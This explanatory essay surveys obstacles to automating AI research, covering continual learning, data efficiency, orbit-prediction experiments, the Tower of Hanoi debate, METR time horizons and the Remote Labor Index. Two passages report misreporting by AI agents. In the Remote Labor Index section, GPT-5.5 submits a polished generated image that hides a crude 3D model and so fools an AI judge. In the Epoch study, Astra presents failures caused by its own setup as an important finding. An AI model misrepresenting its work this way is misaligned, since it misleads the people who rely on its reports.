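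Examples in the context window don't always replace practice. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI staff regularly do. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to use, while a human designer made a clean and simple one.

The alternative is to keep changing the weights, which risks catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured this in 2025 using a model with a large bank of small memory slots, only a few of which are active at a time. They taught it new facts by training only the slots that the new material used much more than ordinary text did. Its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%. Training all the weights of a model lowered the score by 89%, and a popular method that trains a small add-on lowered it by 71%, although the models learned about as many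 new facts each way. The reduction in forgetting is impressive, but remembering facts is much easier than getting better at a job over several months.

An AI company can also work around the lack of continual learning, though slowly. It trains new models every few months, and it can include records of what earlier agents tried and whether it worked in the training data. An agent that never improves while in use would be frustrating to work with, but its successor could still benefit from its experience. The lack of continual learning therefore seems more likely to slow automated AI research than to stop it.

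### Learning from little data

By age 13, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as much. Larger models learn more from each token, but developers have usually increased the data as well, so scaling up hasn't closed this gap.

BabyLM, a contest that began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from at most 100 million words, including transcribed speech and children's books. On the organisers' tests, which mostly covered grammar and simple language understanding, the first year's best entry beat some models trained on trillions of words. It read the same text many times, which no child does, and it lacked a large model's knowledge of history or programming. The result suggests that learning grammar takes far less text than developers use, and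 that much of the rest supplies knowledge that no child has.

Children also see what people are talking about. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore occasionally between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned which words went with which scenes. When the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, it picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test covered only 22 words, but the network had learned them from recordings of about 1% of the child's waking hours.

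Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a young child has received more data than a large language model if vision is counted. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves together have two million fibres that each carry ten bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, around 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Most of this visual data is very repetitive, however, and blind children learn to talk well without it.

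Another objection is that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already supplied information about the world. But the size of the genome limits how much. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or 775 megabytes. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights at two bytes each, or 810 gigabytes, about 1,000 times as much. So evolution can't have supplied anything like a finished set of weights. It could have supplied a better learning rule or a useful arrangement of the brain, and a small amount of such information might greatly reduce the experience a child needs.

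Training can play a similar role for a model. Astra trained on far more data than any person could read, and its results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that an inefficient learning process can produce an efficient learner, at least for puzzle games.

In coding and mathematics, where a verifier can check answers to any number of practice problems, needing a lot of data mainly makes training expensive. It is a more serious handicap when each piece of evidence requires a long training run. An automated researcher that needed 20 such runs to notice what a person would see after two would waste most of a company's computing power.

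### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why with a law of gravity that also applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also finds Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position.

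The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. It did badly on the rest. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions. All five were nonsense, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three didn't include the distance at all. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time. This makes it unlikely that the test itself was at fault.

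Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model to reconstruct an Othello board from the moves so far. The model often got pieces wrong, but the same moves were legal on its board as on the real one, so it had learned little beyond what it needed to predict moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to how the model received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The tokens did not encode that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001, and even after training, the model's internal map of space was badly distorted. A model with such a map can hardly compute distances or the forces that depend on them. More data improved the map, but in small-scale tests, doubling the number of intervals required about 2.2 times as much data for an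 equally good map. With 7,000 intervals, the gains from more data slowed sharply, and enlarging the tokens' internal representations barely helped.

They made three changes. They used ordinary numbers for the coordinates, added noise to the positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and limited how far back the model could look. With the first two changes and a long memory, the model fitted an ellipse to the planet's past path, as Kepler did. With a short memory, it developed an internal representation of the force. The reason is that over a short time step

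next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model given the whole orbit can predict the next position by continuing the curve, but one given only the last two positions has to compute the force, which determines the acceleration.

Liu and colleagues could choose helpful changes much more easily because they already knew which law they were looking for. Their main dataset also had one planet orbiting a sun of constant mass, so it couldn't test whether the model would learn the role of mass. Still, their result is good evidence that the original failure isn't a general limit of transformers. It also supports Vafa's main point, because two models can both predict orbits well when only one has learned the force.

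AI research often needs only Kepler's sort of knowledge. Developers use the scaling formula for a model's loss to plan training runs without a settled theory of why it works. An agent can also run a formula-finding program itself, as Vafa and colleagues did. If AI is weak at finding underlying laws, that might prevent it from inventing a very different way of learning, but it could still make many smaller improvements to the present one.

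### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many people took as evidence that language models don't really reason. Its best-known test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Models that reason at length before answering solved small towers but began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, and failed completely on larger ones.

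*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the fault lay with the tests. Some of the larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, yet models lost marks for failing to solve them. For the Tower of Hanoi, Alex Lawsen, who wrote the rebuttal with Anthropic's Claude, asked models for a short program instead of a full list of moves. They handled 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen later said that the rebuttal had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but it was right about the river crossing. The programming result is less convincing, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks and a model could have memorized one.

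More careful retests gave different results for the two puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. It easily solved river crossings with over 100 pairs of travellers, provided a solution existed. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi, and they never ran out, so the token limit wasn't the main reason they failed.

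The models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi were real, but they needn't mean that the models couldn't reason about the puzzle, because a small, steady error rate is enough to make accuracy collapse suddenly as disks are added. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. A model that makes one mistake every 40 moves on average would solve five disks 46% of the time and eight disks only 0.2% of the time.

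This sort of error has a known remedy. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant's AI lab solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They had several fresh copies of a small model vote on each move. But people had supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and few research projects divide so neatly.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR's time horizon measures reliability on a wider range of work, mostly in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts. Task length is the time a person would need, so a model may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

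The method times skilled people on each task and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. In a simple form,

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, H is about 12 hours and b about 0.6, which gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 70 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

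| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon grew by less than half. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, the newer model can sometimes complete much longer tasks but is not much more dependable on short ones.

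Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or nearly four hours for Opus 4.6. The measured value is much lower, which suggests that some fairly short tasks contain something the model can't do. Extra attempts or votes would help less with such tasks than with the Tower of Hanoi.

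A model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, is hard to measure for the best models because they complete most of the tasks. METR needs many tasks long enough for these models to fail, but a single human attempt at a 16-hour task takes two working days, and some people don't finish. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had, and it reported the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview only as at least 16 hours.

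Estimates of shorter time horizons also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long people took on the tasks. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. They could still be wrong if the people METR timed on harder tasks were also more skilled, and the available data can't show whether they were.

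Doubling the length of the tasks AI can complete doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

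METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. Models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. Designing tests is part of AI research, so this second result is more direct evidence of a remaining gap than anything in the original chart.

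### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests whether agents can complete whole freelance projects. It has 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

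At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the results from July 2026.

| Model | Share of projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The increase came partly from better models, but the testers had also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until the work passed its review, and had raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $50 ($150 for Fable 5). Companies have released stronger models since July, so the current figure is probably higher.

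Agents' success rate did not fall as the time a professional would need for a project went up, which is the opposite of what METR finds in coding. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the long strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Length seems to be less of an obstacle than unfamiliar tools and unclear standards.

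The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which its researchers had adjusted to match human ratings of older models. The judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human raters. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge would notice this only by opening the model in the right software, which current agents do badly. A self-improvement loop that relied on this judge would reward the deception.

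Other tests of professional work give higher scores. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best model passes 45.9% of the tasks, which have checkable outcomes, and Astra passes 42.6%. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, are well defined and self-contained. Even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

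The study by Hong and colleagues comes closer to AI research. They gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and the two best, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. All of the work would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

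A supervisor would probably catch this mistake, but a fully automated laboratory might plan its next experiments around it. Poor judgment on loosely defined work therefore seems the most likely of the four gaps to prevent full automation. It doesn't prevent AI from helping, since METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while people stayed in charge. Reinforcement learning could address the gap if developers could score judgment well, but so far they have nothing as dependable as a proof checker or a unit test.

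### Is deep learning enough?

LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that small errors accumulate when a model produces text one token at a time, and that predicting text doesn't teach it how the physical world behaves. Results on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle show that errors can accumulate this way, though checks and votes can sometimes remove them. LeCun's alternative still uses deep learning. He wants networks that learn from video and other sensory data by predicting abstract features of what comes next, and then use those predictions to plan.

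The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since before ChatGPT that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data and need explicit symbols and rules alongside them. The orbit experiment supports the first claim, but the second has become harder to test because agents now write and run programs, which are explicit rules. Marcus sees this as evidence that he was right, and others see it as a neural network using a tool, but they disagree less about whether it works.

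In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver argued that systems which learn mainly from human text will run out of things to learn from it. They want agents that act over months or years and learn from measurable results, such as a user's sleep or exam marks, and they expect such agents to surpass people. Reinforcement learning with verifiers already trains systems on measurable results, but it usually uses short, separate problems, and learning stops before release.

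Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI already has human-level intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now "artificial systems that are generally intelligent". In the four authors' view, general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect or resemble a human mind, and they point out that nobody expects a person to be an expert in every field.

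Their critics reply that people and language models aren't comparable, because we know that engineers built the models and trained them to predict text. This isn't a very good reply, because Nanda's network shows that knowing how a network was trained doesn't reveal what method it learned. The better objection is that current systems can meet the comment's standard despite all four gaps. Someone can accept that these systems are generally intelligent and still doubt that they could run a research programme alone.

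Surveys show that many researchers are sceptical. In one survey, for a report the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The respondents weren't a random sample, and "current approaches" is vague. Some respondents at the time may not have counted agents that keep notes, run experiments and train on the results.

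In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive, whatever method produced it. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2047. Very roughly, the experts' answers imply a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

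Neither question was about automated AI research. A system could fail the institute's definition because it was mediocre at architecture or accounting, and still be good enough at machine learning to build its successor.
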